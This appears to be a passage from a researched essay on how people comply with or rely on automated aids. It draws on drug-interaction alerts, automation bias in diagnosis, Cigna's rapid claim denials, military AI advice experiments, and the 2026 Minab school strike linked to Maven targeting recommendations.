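Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested this in two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures. An automated aid sounded an alarm when it detected a failure. When the aid was unreliable, people who got more false alarms did worse at handling failures. People whose aid missed more failures did worse at their other tasks, presumably because they were watching the gauges.

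Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking to check where pilots' attention went. They gave 39 student pilots a similar mission with ten system failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was 60% reliable, making either three false alarms and one miss or three misses and one false alarm.

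| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent looking at the gauges, when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before first looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The delay is measured from the alarm, or from the failure for pilots without an aid. Pilots whose aid tended to miss failures looked at the gauges more often but still responded immediately to an alarm. Pilots who got false alarms took almost as long to look as those with no aid, and then spent several more seconds checking whether the alarm was true.

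The false alarms reduced detection the most. Busy pilots who got them detected fewer than half as many failures as busy pilots without an aid. These figures are rough because each group had only about ten pilots. When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure. A hospital could therefore find that doctors handle its alerts well in a quiet test room and still have a serious problem in its emergency department.

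### Can false alarms also make people distrust silence?

Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were "relatively independent". They changed their minds after their experiment with Jason McCarley, in which students used a joystick while watching a gauge. Students whose aid was prone to misses agreed with every true alarm and responded as fast as those with a perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance.

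False alarms, however, affected both compliance and reliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for those with a perfect aid. They also steered badly before any alarm sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge even though the aid never missed a failure and they could have relied on it to warn them.

Dixon and colleagues suggested three possible reasons. The alarm sounds themselves may have been distracting. False alarms may also damage trust in general because they are so noticeable, whereas people often don't discover a miss until later, if at all. Or students may have looked at the gauge early to judge the next alarm faster. This last explanation seems quite likely, because a student who expects an alarm on nearly every trial has good reason to prepare.

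In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017), 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while a second system gave them signals. Everyone used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability, but for some people its errors were mostly false alarms and for others mostly misses. The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance.

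The separation was only partial even there. In *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, Chancey reports that false alarms also affected reliance indirectly, by lowering trust. Misses had no such effect. People whose machine misses things may watch more closely without trusting it any less.

In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested whether the pattern arises only because false alarms are easier to notice. They had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid, and made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. Both kinds of error then lowered trust by similar amounts. Compliance was still higher when the aid was prone to misses, and reliance was higher when it was prone to false alarms.

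The basic pattern is well supported, and noticeability doesn't account for it. Strict independence is harder to defend, because false alarms sometimes reduce reliance too. How often this happens probably depends on how frequent the false alarms are and how hard the person is working.

A moderate number of false alarms can even be useful. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a cockpit display that warned of collisions. It made equal numbers of false alarms and misses at one setting, and four false alarms for every miss at the other. Pilots complied less at the second setting, but they judged conflicts more accurately and flew better. A hospital that removed every alert prone to false alarms could lose this benefit.

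Distrust of an unreliable machine can also spread to a reliable one. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people monitored two drones. When one was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though the other was perfectly reliable. If doctors respond to a hospital's alerts in the same way, thousands of worthless warnings could make them ignore the few useful ones. That would help explain why clinicians in Edrees and colleagues' study overrode most of the former hard stops.

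### Distrust, habituation or overload?

"Alert fatigue" can refer to at least three processes. In learned distrust, doctors have learned that the alerts are usually wrong. In habituation, they respond less to any alert they have seen many times, even a useful one. In overload, they face so much information that they can't sort the useful alerts from the rest.

The remedy depends on why doctors override alerts. If they distrust the alerts, the hospital should make them more accurate. If doctors have become habituated to the alerts, it should change how they look or retire old ones. If doctors are overloaded, it should cut the number of alerts or simplify the work.

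"Fatigue" is a poor name for learned distrust. In Newton and colleagues' interviews, one participant said of the hospital's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from habituation. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians' software gave them alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and reminders about recommended care such as vaccines and cancer screening.

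Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients and visits a clinician had made no difference, so a busy clinic alone didn't seem to be the problem.

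Ancker and colleagues tracked six newly introduced reminders and found no sign of habituation. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, who had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

But six reminders are not many, and the typical clinician was already getting more than 4,000 a year. A clinician who has stopped noticing pop-ups may ignore a new one from its first day, leaving no decline to measure. Ancker and colleagues themselves cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

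The researchers' findings about repeated reminders are also ambiguous. Clinicians who had rejected a reminder rejected 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it the first time. The researchers treat repeats as a source of overload, because each one takes effort to dismiss and probably adds little information. But the clinicians may have already made up their minds. A clinician who knows that a patient has refused a vaccine would also keep rejecting the reminder, without being tired, overloaded or distrustful.

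The study's drug-alert data provide little evidence about any of the three processes, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of these alerts and acceptance had almost no room to fall. After overriding a drug alert once, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and doctors 0.2%, a large relative difference, but both groups overrode nearly all of them.

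The study is decent evidence that clinicians are less likely to accept reminders when they get more of them and when more of them are repeats. It can't separate overload from learned distrust, since clinicians who get more reminders may also get more useless ones. To separate the two, a hospital would have to make its alerts more accurate without reducing their number, and see whether doctors began to heed them.

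### When the machine is nearly always right

People check a machine less when it has been right for a long time. In the eye-tracking experiment, student pilots with a perfect aid spent less than half as much time looking at the gauges as those without one. This was sensible, because the aid never failed. Researchers call it complacency when people check less than the risk of failure warrants.

An analyst who checks a machine less after it improves is not necessarily careless, because checking is less useful when errors are rarer. But the analyst then has less practice at finding the errors that remain and expects them less.

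People don't always depend more on a machine the longer they use it. In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) had 131 people supervise several simulated drones. Their accuracy fell over the session, especially with less reliable automation, but they came to depend on the automation less.

Most of these experiments also used machines that were wrong far too often to produce complacency. Yamani describes error rates of around 30% in earlier experiments as unrealistically high. If a machine is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of ten correct outputs in a row is about 3%. If it is right 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. Participants in a typical experiment therefore rarely see the long runs of correct outputs that the crew of a good weapon system would see.

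### Why people miss rare errors

Research on visual search offers better evidence about rare events. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one, and about 40% of the same weapons when only 2% of the bags did.

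*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* extends this to much rarer targets, using millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. Players were very poor at finding the rarest items. Laboratories can seldom study such rare targets, because a volunteer would have to search thousands of images to see a handful of them. The game provided enough searches, but its players had even less at stake than Wolfe's volunteers.

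Patrick Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that when targets are rare, people usually miss a larger share of them and raise fewer false alarms. This suggests that they lean more towards answering "nothing there" and stop searching sooner. Some of the misses may come from responding too fast, since people can catch some of their mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer.

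The same effect could contribute to the habits of both clinicians and weapon supervisors. A doctor who sees mostly false alerts may come to lean towards overriding, and an officer who sees mostly correct nominations may come to lean towards approving. The doctor would then miss a larger share of the correct alerts, and the officer a larger share of the wrong nominations, than if these were common. This is an extrapolation from experiments in which people searched images for objects, and judging an alert or a nomination also requires other knowledge.

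### When the machine points to the wrong place

A machine can also mislead people who don't trust it much. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested 112 professional airport screeners and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to search each X-ray for bombs, guns and knives. Software drew red frames around possible explosives and correctly marked 75% of the bombs.

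The software also drew 32 wrong frames. Some screeners saw these only on harmless bags, some only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the rest on both. Screeners missed more knives when frames drew their attention to the wrong part of a bag, and the groups differed by about eight percentage points. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was less clear.

Yet these screeners did not blindly follow the machine. They found 90% to 93% of the bombs, so they must have spotted at least three-fifths of those the software missed, and they recognised many of the wrong frames. Huegli and colleagues argue that this is evidence against complacency, and that screeners could hardly become complacent when only 48 of 80 frames were correct.

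So a reviewer can reject what the machine has marked and still overlook something because of it. An analyst might correctly reject a box around a truck but spend the available seconds on the truck and miss people nearby, and this would still be counted as a success in a rejection rate.

Huegli and colleagues expect wrong frames to cause more misses at real checkpoints, where threats are rarer. Nearly a quarter of the bags in the experiment contained a weapon or bomb, compared with only 2% to 4% at airports, even counting the fake threats that airports add to their images.

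### Students, professionals and soldiers

Much of the evidence about compliance and reliance comes from students and student pilots, while the findings on airport screening and primary care come from working professionals. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) is a useful check on the student results because it tested 17 active-duty US Army aviators.

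The aviators handled four simulated flying tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation, which was 70% or 90% reliable. They used it about equally at both levels, and their stated trust didn't predict how much they used it. Questionnaires therefore may not reveal whether soldiers trust a machine too much. The similar use at both levels is weaker evidence that reliability doesn't matter, because each trial lasted only about five minutes, giving the aviators little time to notice the difference.

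The software prompted the aviators to switch on the automation when their performance slipped, and they followed these prompts more often when their workload was high. In the eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, busy student pilots neglected alarms. The results may differ because following a prompt reduced the aviators' work, whereas each alarm gave the student pilots more to do. If so, a heavy workload could make doctors more likely to ignore warnings and officers more likely to accept nominations. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

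None of these experiments took place in combat, where the reviewer may be in danger and a wrong answer may kill someone. Chancey and colleagues found that particular aspects of trust influenced behaviour only in their high-risk group, so even laboratory risk changed the results. Patriot's history fits the idea that success makes people complacent, but the Army also trained its crews to trust the software, so we can't tell from the 2003 shootdowns how much of that trust came from experience with the machine and how much from instructors.

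## Do the patterns reverse inside medicine and inside the military?

Both patterns reverse when the task changes, so profession doesn't explain doctors' scepticism or soldiers' obedience. Doctors often follow wrong advice from diagnostic software, and doctors at one large American insurer reportedly signed off a computer's claim denials in bulk. Army cadets mostly kept their own answers after hearing from an AI, and the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner even though the ship's computer held correct data about it.

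### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, and the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were correct only 46% of the time.

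Explanations of an AI model's predictions don't seem to help clinicians much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. Working alone, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. A reasonably good AI model raised this by three percentage points. A deliberately biased one, which for instance favored a diagnosis of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11. Among clinicians who also saw a map of the parts of the X-ray behind the biased model's prediction, which could have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by nine points.

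Training in AI doesn't fully protect doctors either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of such training. Half received sound advice from a chatbot on six written cases, and the other half received advice with errors planted in three of the six. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. Because only half the cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the overall drop of 12 percentage points.

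These trials contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in its software, and no patient was waiting for the answer. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. Access to the predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of them. So doctors can't be said to defer to diagnostic AI in general. But they clearly err in both directions with it, while the complaint about drug alerts is nearly always that doctors dismiss too many.

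This could be because diagnostic suggestions, unlike drug alerts, are usually right, concern the particular patient, and often arrive while the doctor is still deciding. A doctor who follows suggestions that are right 70% of the time acts more sensibly than one who obeys alerts that are right 8% of the time, even though the first doctor will look too trusting whenever a researcher plants an error.

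### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The closest medical counterpart to the accusations about Lavender comes from health insurance. In the United States, an insurer can refuse to pay for a test or treatment it considers medically unnecessary, and many states expect a doctor to make that judgement. ProPublica's 2023 investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described how software at Cigna, one of the largest insurers, compared the code for each procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on an approved list, the software proposed a denial, and a company doctor signed it.

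According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting 50 denials took around ten seconds and that nobody opened the patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine tests, and that the review didn't deny anyone care because it took place after treatment. That last point is true, but the patient could still get the bill. Members of Congress and state regulators asked the company for information, patients sued in California, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of their case proceed. California also passed a law in 2024 that bars insurers from letting software alone deny care as medically unnecessary. Such a rule is weak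 if regulators only check for a signature, since every one of Cigna's denials already had one.

The 1.2 seconds measure effort and don't establish how many denials were wrong. Some mismatched codes presumably pointed to unnecessary tests. But a doctor who hasn't opened the file can't tell when an unusual test made sense, so these were nominal approvals in the strict sense. Automation bias is probably the wrong name for them. The doctors may have had no opinion about the software's accuracy, because the company had designed a money-saving process that didn't require one.

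With Cigna's claims, as with drug alerts, the quick click was the one that cleared the screen. A Cigna doctor who disagreed with the software would have had to open a file and take a claim out of the batch. The case also rules out a bias towards treating people as the explanation for drug-alert overrides, because doctors there clicked through denials that left patients without payment for their tests.

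### West Point cadets and civilians

The best experiment on the military side is Kahn and colleagues' *What is Human in Judgment?*, which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 civilians of similar age from nine countries who had attended university. Both groups judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail.

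After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with either seven or ten seconds per picture. The first five were easier, and everything needed for the right answer was visible. After answering, participants usually received advice from a "team member", described as either an AI or a human analyst and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

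The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice:

| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The adjusted estimates are about twice the raw ones, mainly because the raw percentages divide by all the rounds, including those in which the AI gave correct advice and there was no wrong suggestion to follow. The adjusted estimates come from a statistical model of only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data, and they account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They better measure how often wrong advice misled people. By these estimates, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12, and civilians almost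 one time in five.

The figures on refusing correct advice are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that such refusals, which they call algorithm aversion, were far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the denominators seem to include every round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. For 236 cadets, five easier rounds each with AI advice in four-ninths of the rounds would give about 524 rounds with advice, very close to the 516 counted. The civilian numbers match in the same way.

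If that is right, a cadet who correctly labelled an aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the answer was counted as refusing correct advice. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' rounds, and they didn't switch in 229 of them, or 89%. If all of those were real refusals, the cadets must have got nearly nine in ten easy pictures wrong at first, yet they scored 77% in practice. If they did equally well in these rounds, they would already have been right in about 199 of the 258, leaving 59 in which the AI could correct them. They would then have accepted the correction in about 29 and refused it in about 30. This is a rough estimate, but refusing good advice half the time is a very different finding from refusing it in 44% of all rounds. The similarity between cadets and civilians may also be an artefact.

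The result about wrong advice is more solid, though it may reflect skill as much as judgement about AI. The civilians averaged 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answer. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure a person's skill well. The researchers also could not remove every difference between the samples. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made AI much more familiar.

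The advice was right only half the time, so ignoring it would not have hurt participants' results on average. They didn't know that, and the cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made hardly any difference. This is sensible behaviour, and it suggests that the cadets had no special deference to machines.

Still, the experiment was a 12-minute survey that cadets took for a tiny amount of course credit. They had not yet commanded anyone, they all formed a view before hearing the AI's, and no lives depended on their answers. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a military's standing procedures could call for personnel to trust a system more than it deserves. The experiment is decent evidence against the idea that soldiers are unusually credulous, but it can't show how they act when they have a queue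 of targets and a commander waiting.

### A crew that disbelieved its own data

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The airliner didn't answer their radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, they fired two missiles and killed all 290 people aboard.

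Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion because, they say, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a slightly weaker version of this claim. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but sailors in the ship's combat centre reported that it was descending towards them and sending a military code. Fogarty attributed the false reports to stress and unconscious distortion of the data by sailors who already expected an attack.

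The large displays also didn't show altitude, so crew members had to read it as a number on a smaller screen and compare readings over time. "Aversion" is therefore a questionable label, since much of this crew probably never took in the correct answer.

The crew that shot down Flight 655 overrode or misread a machine that was right. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 made the same kind of mistake by believing a machine that was wrong. Both crews thought they were under attack and had minutes or less to decide. Making crews more sceptical of their computers might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved Flight 655 and could have made that kind of accident more likely.

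### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13. Early reports gave higher totals, and in April the local prosecutor lowered the official Iranian count from 168 to 156.

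The strike is the most serious known case in which people may have approved a bad target from Maven. The official findings and the anonymous reports differ greatly in how much they reveal, so it helps to consider them separately.

The United States has said very little on the record. ProPublica reported that President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without providing evidence, that Iran had hit the school. A few days later, the Pentagon opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, which is the nearest the military has come to accepting responsibility. An unnamed official told the Associated Press (2026) that the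 military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit.

The investigation's findings were still secret in late November (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Centcom declined to comment, citing the pending investigation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

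A UN fact-finding mission found that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe this was a war crime. The finding doesn't settle how the school got onto a target list.

### How the school became a target

The public has to rely mostly on anonymous sources for that. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said military records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and Maven then recommended it for attack on the first day. They also said some Centcom staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site.

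An American analyst had reportedly recorded that the building was a school, but the note never reached the database that planners used. The Decoder, relaying LA Times and Bloomberg reporting, describes flaws in two Defense Intelligence Agency databases and a delayed move from the older one to its replacement. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the agency didn't address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts. Press reports also say that people ignored warnings, including prompts to verify the target again before striking.

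Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also relies on unnamed sources but has a different emphasis. Satellite images showed that the site had gained new walls and a separate entrance, and public information showed a school there. But a reviewer with only the outdated records would have had little reason to doubt the target. An analyst could have found the change by comparing old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison.

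These accounts are compatible. If the record was wrong and Maven repeated it, a reviewer who compared the recommendation with the record would have found that they matched and missed the error. Any number of officers could have approved the target this way without really checking it. A useful check had to draw on something outside the database, such as a recent photograph or the missing note.

The reported absence of the civilian-harm specialists also matters, because looking for that outside information was part of their job. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon hired about 166 people for this work after 2022, under a plan that included using AI to reduce the risk to civilians. It argues that the Minab strike was just the kind of mistake they were there to prevent. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions affecting the team's role. The specialists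 might still have missed the error, since they too could have been overwhelmed on a day with more than 1,000 strikes.

### What part did AI play?

Nobody outside the investigation knows how much of the work on this target AI did or how long anyone spent reviewing it. Maven includes ordinary databases and planning tools as well as AI models. Bloomberg's sources say Maven recommended the site, which could mean either that an AI model analyzed the evidence and rated the site a good target or that ordinary software copied an old entry onto a list. The Pentagon says that Maven doesn't select targets independently and that commanders decide on strikes. David Petraeus, a retired general, has said he believes a human made the final decision in this case. That is likely, but it is his own assessment.

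Database errors can lead to deaths even when no AI is involved. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such errors didn't have the embassy's current address, and that an intelligence officer's doubts about the target had not stopped the strike. The reports about Minab describe a very similar failure, including doubts that didn't reach the right people.

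This type of mistake did not require AI, but AI could still have made it more likely. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up this type of error if it just copies what the military already does. A planner in 1999 spent days on one target and had some chance of hearing a colleague's doubts. Software that compiles a list in minutes removes much of that time, and a recommendation from an advanced system may also look as if someone has already checked it. The sources who spoke of overconfidence seem to have meant this, but their claim remains anonymous and second-hand.

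The military's response suggests it saw room for improvement in the software. Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether civilians use a building, but it still can't correct the official databases by itself.

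Minab also doesn't establish an error rate. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and claimed that all of them were legitimate. News organisations have reported damage to other civilian sites, and critics blame overreliance on AI for some of it. Without a review of a random sample of those strikes, one terrible case doesn't show whether the process fails rarely or often.

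### Which explanations survive

Profession may matter, but it can't be the main reason for the contrast between drug-warning overrides and weapon approvals. Doctors accept machine outputs when they read AI-marked images or work through an insurer's queue, and military personnel reject them in experiments and sometimes in battle.

The distinction between machines that propose decisions and machines that object to them fits these cases much better than the distinction between medicine and the military. Cigna's software proposed denials, the suggestions in the mammography study arrived with the images, and Maven reportedly recommended the school. In each case people tended to go along. At West Point, the participants answered first, so the AI could only agree or object, and the cadets mostly kept their answers, as prescribers do when they override drug warnings. If the reports about ignored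 warnings at Minab are right, people in the same targeting process accepted a machine's proposal and then dismissed objections to it, so both failures can evidently occur together in the military.

The Vincennes doesn't fit this account. Its crew had to act to fire, and the correct data was a reason not to. Their expectation of an attack explains the decision better, and it probably also contributed to the Tornado shootdown. Clinicians don't face a comparable fear for their own lives when they prescribe.

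A history of false alarms still explains drug-alert overrides well, but it can't explain why the cadets ignored an AI they had no experience with. It also explains little about Cigna, where reviewers reportedly didn't look at the cases at all. Cigna's management had decided how much reviewers would see and how long each review would take. If the anonymous accounts of Minab are accurate, the Pentagon had made similar decisions before anyone saw a target, by cutting staff from the team that looked for civilians and leaving planners with a database that still listed a school as a military site.

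## What has made drug alerts more useful, and what did it cost?

Hospitals choose which drug pairs trigger an alert, who receives it, and whether that person can click past it. Researchers have tested changes to all of these settings. Several changes made alerts more useful, but they usually also led to missed dangers, delayed treatment or more work for staff.

Standard interaction alerts have a fairly weak record. Bell and colleagues could separate the effects of different alert types in 43 of their 69 studies. Interaction alerts improved prescribing in 5 of 10 studies, while alerts that used a laboratory result did so in 9 of 11. But most of the studies were poor. For example, only about a fifth of the non-randomised ones allowed for seasonal changes. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that information about the patient makes alerts better.

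### Fewer alerts or better ones

A hospital can cut false alarms by requiring stronger grounds for a warning, but it will then miss more dangerous orders unless the software also gets better at telling them from safe ones. The table illustrates this with the invented hospital, where 10 of 1,000 orders are dangerous. The stricter version is the same software with a higher threshold, so its discrimination (d′) stays at about 2.6. The better version has a d′ of about 3.6.

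| | Original | Stricter | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged, of 10 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Safe orders flagged, of 990 | 99 | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 38% | 47% |
| Ideal override rate | 92% | 63% | 53% |

The stricter version lets four dangerous orders through without any warning, compared with one before, even though override statistics would make it look like a success. Whether patients are safer depends on how often doctors heed the remaining alerts. If doctors used to heed a third of the nine correct alerts, they stopped three dangerous orders. They would now have to heed half of the six remaining correct alerts to stop as many.

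Something like this may have happened at Johns Hopkins Bayview, where Knight and colleagues studied the effect of switching off alerts for interactions of intermediate severity. Interaction alerts fell from 19,217 to 4,461. The share that doctors accepted nearly doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, but the number they accepted fell from about 400 to about 170. The lost acceptances may have been unimportant, or may have led doctors to cancel useful drugs. The override rate can't be used to tell whether either was true. It would have fallen even if doctors had treated the severe alerts exactly as before, provided they had accepted the removed alerts less often.

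*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* therefore advises managers to monitor several measures besides overrides, including response times and patient outcomes.

A system that shows few alerts may also be missing some that it should show. *Variation in high-priority drug-drug interaction alerts across institutions and electronic health records* reports a test of 19 American record systems using simulated orders. Only 69% of the high-priority drug pairs produced an alert, and results for individual systems ranged from 4 of 15 pairs to 14 of 15. A doctor who sees no warning can't tell whether the software checked the pair and found it acceptable or never checked it. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient-safety research, lists overdependence on alerts among the unintended consequences of this software.

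### Ranking alerts by severity

Ranking warnings by severity makes the dangerous ones stand out without removing the others. A hospital might block orders for the most dangerous drug pairs, interrupt the doctor for moderately dangerous ones, and show the rest as notes that need no response.

*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* summarises the most striking result in favour of ranking alerts, from a study by Paterno and colleagues. In 2004, two hospitals used the same service to check for drug interactions, but only one ranked its alerts. Clinicians at that hospital accepted 100% of the most severe warnings, compared with 34% at the other. But 100% acceptance looks more like the result of a block than of persuasion. The practices that Slight and colleagues studied blocked prescriptions that triggered top-tier alerts, and if Paterno's hospital did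 the same, its clinicians could not have overridden those warnings.

Clinicians' response to ranked alerts can also depend on the record software they use. In *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, Wright, Aaron and colleagues studied 3,277 outpatient clinicians before and after a move to a commercial record system. Interruptive alerts increased sixfold, and clinicians accepted a smaller share as the number rose. Acceptance ranged from 5% to 100%, depending on the alert's tier and the record system.

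A ranking of alerts is only as good as the severity grades it uses. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports that experts wanted severity to reflect the benefit of combining two drugs as well as the risk, but database companies have to grade each pair for a generic patient. One expert added that an interaction should count as more severe if the doctor has an easy alternative, which makes sense because the doctor can then heed the warning with little trouble. Hospitals also disagree on how many grades to have.

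At Leuven, even the top grade contained so many false alarms that a louder warning would have done little.

How an alert looks may matter as much to its acceptance as how severe it is. Across 50,788 drug-interaction alerts in clinics and hospitals, higher severity was associated with 1.7 times the odds of acceptance, and a better display, such as a clearer colour or shape, was associated with 4.8 times the odds. The two scales aren't directly comparable. Nobody assigned the displays at random, so sites with good displays may also have had better alerts in other ways.

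### Tailoring alerts to intensive care

A Dutch trial provides the best evidence that a short list of alerts can change treatment. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues set out the plan in 2019 in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*. Between 46% and 90% of intensive care patients receive drugs that could interact, about twice the rate on general wards. But doctors in intensive care watch their patients so closely that many standard warnings are pointless. The team decided to alert doctors only to interactions that counted as high-risk in intensive care.

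Nine intensive care units took part between September 2018 and September 2019. All of them began with their usual arrangements and switched to the tailored alerts at different times, in random order. This stepped-wedge design lets researchers compare units that have switched with units that haven't yet. The analysis covered 9,887 patients, 4,353 before the switch and 5,534 after it.

The researchers counted the drugs that patients received, which is a much better measure than clicks. Patients received an average of 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations under the usual arrangements and 26.2 with the tailored alerts. That is a raw reduction of 26%, but the units and their patients also differed in other ways. After adjusting for those differences, the researchers estimated a reduction of 12%, with a confidence interval of 5% to 18%.

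*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, also reports that patients in the trial spent less time in intensive care and that doctors properly monitored more of the high-risk combinations that remained. The shorter stays are encouraging, but length of stay wasn't the trial's main outcome, and a modest change in prescribing seems unlikely to shorten stays by much.

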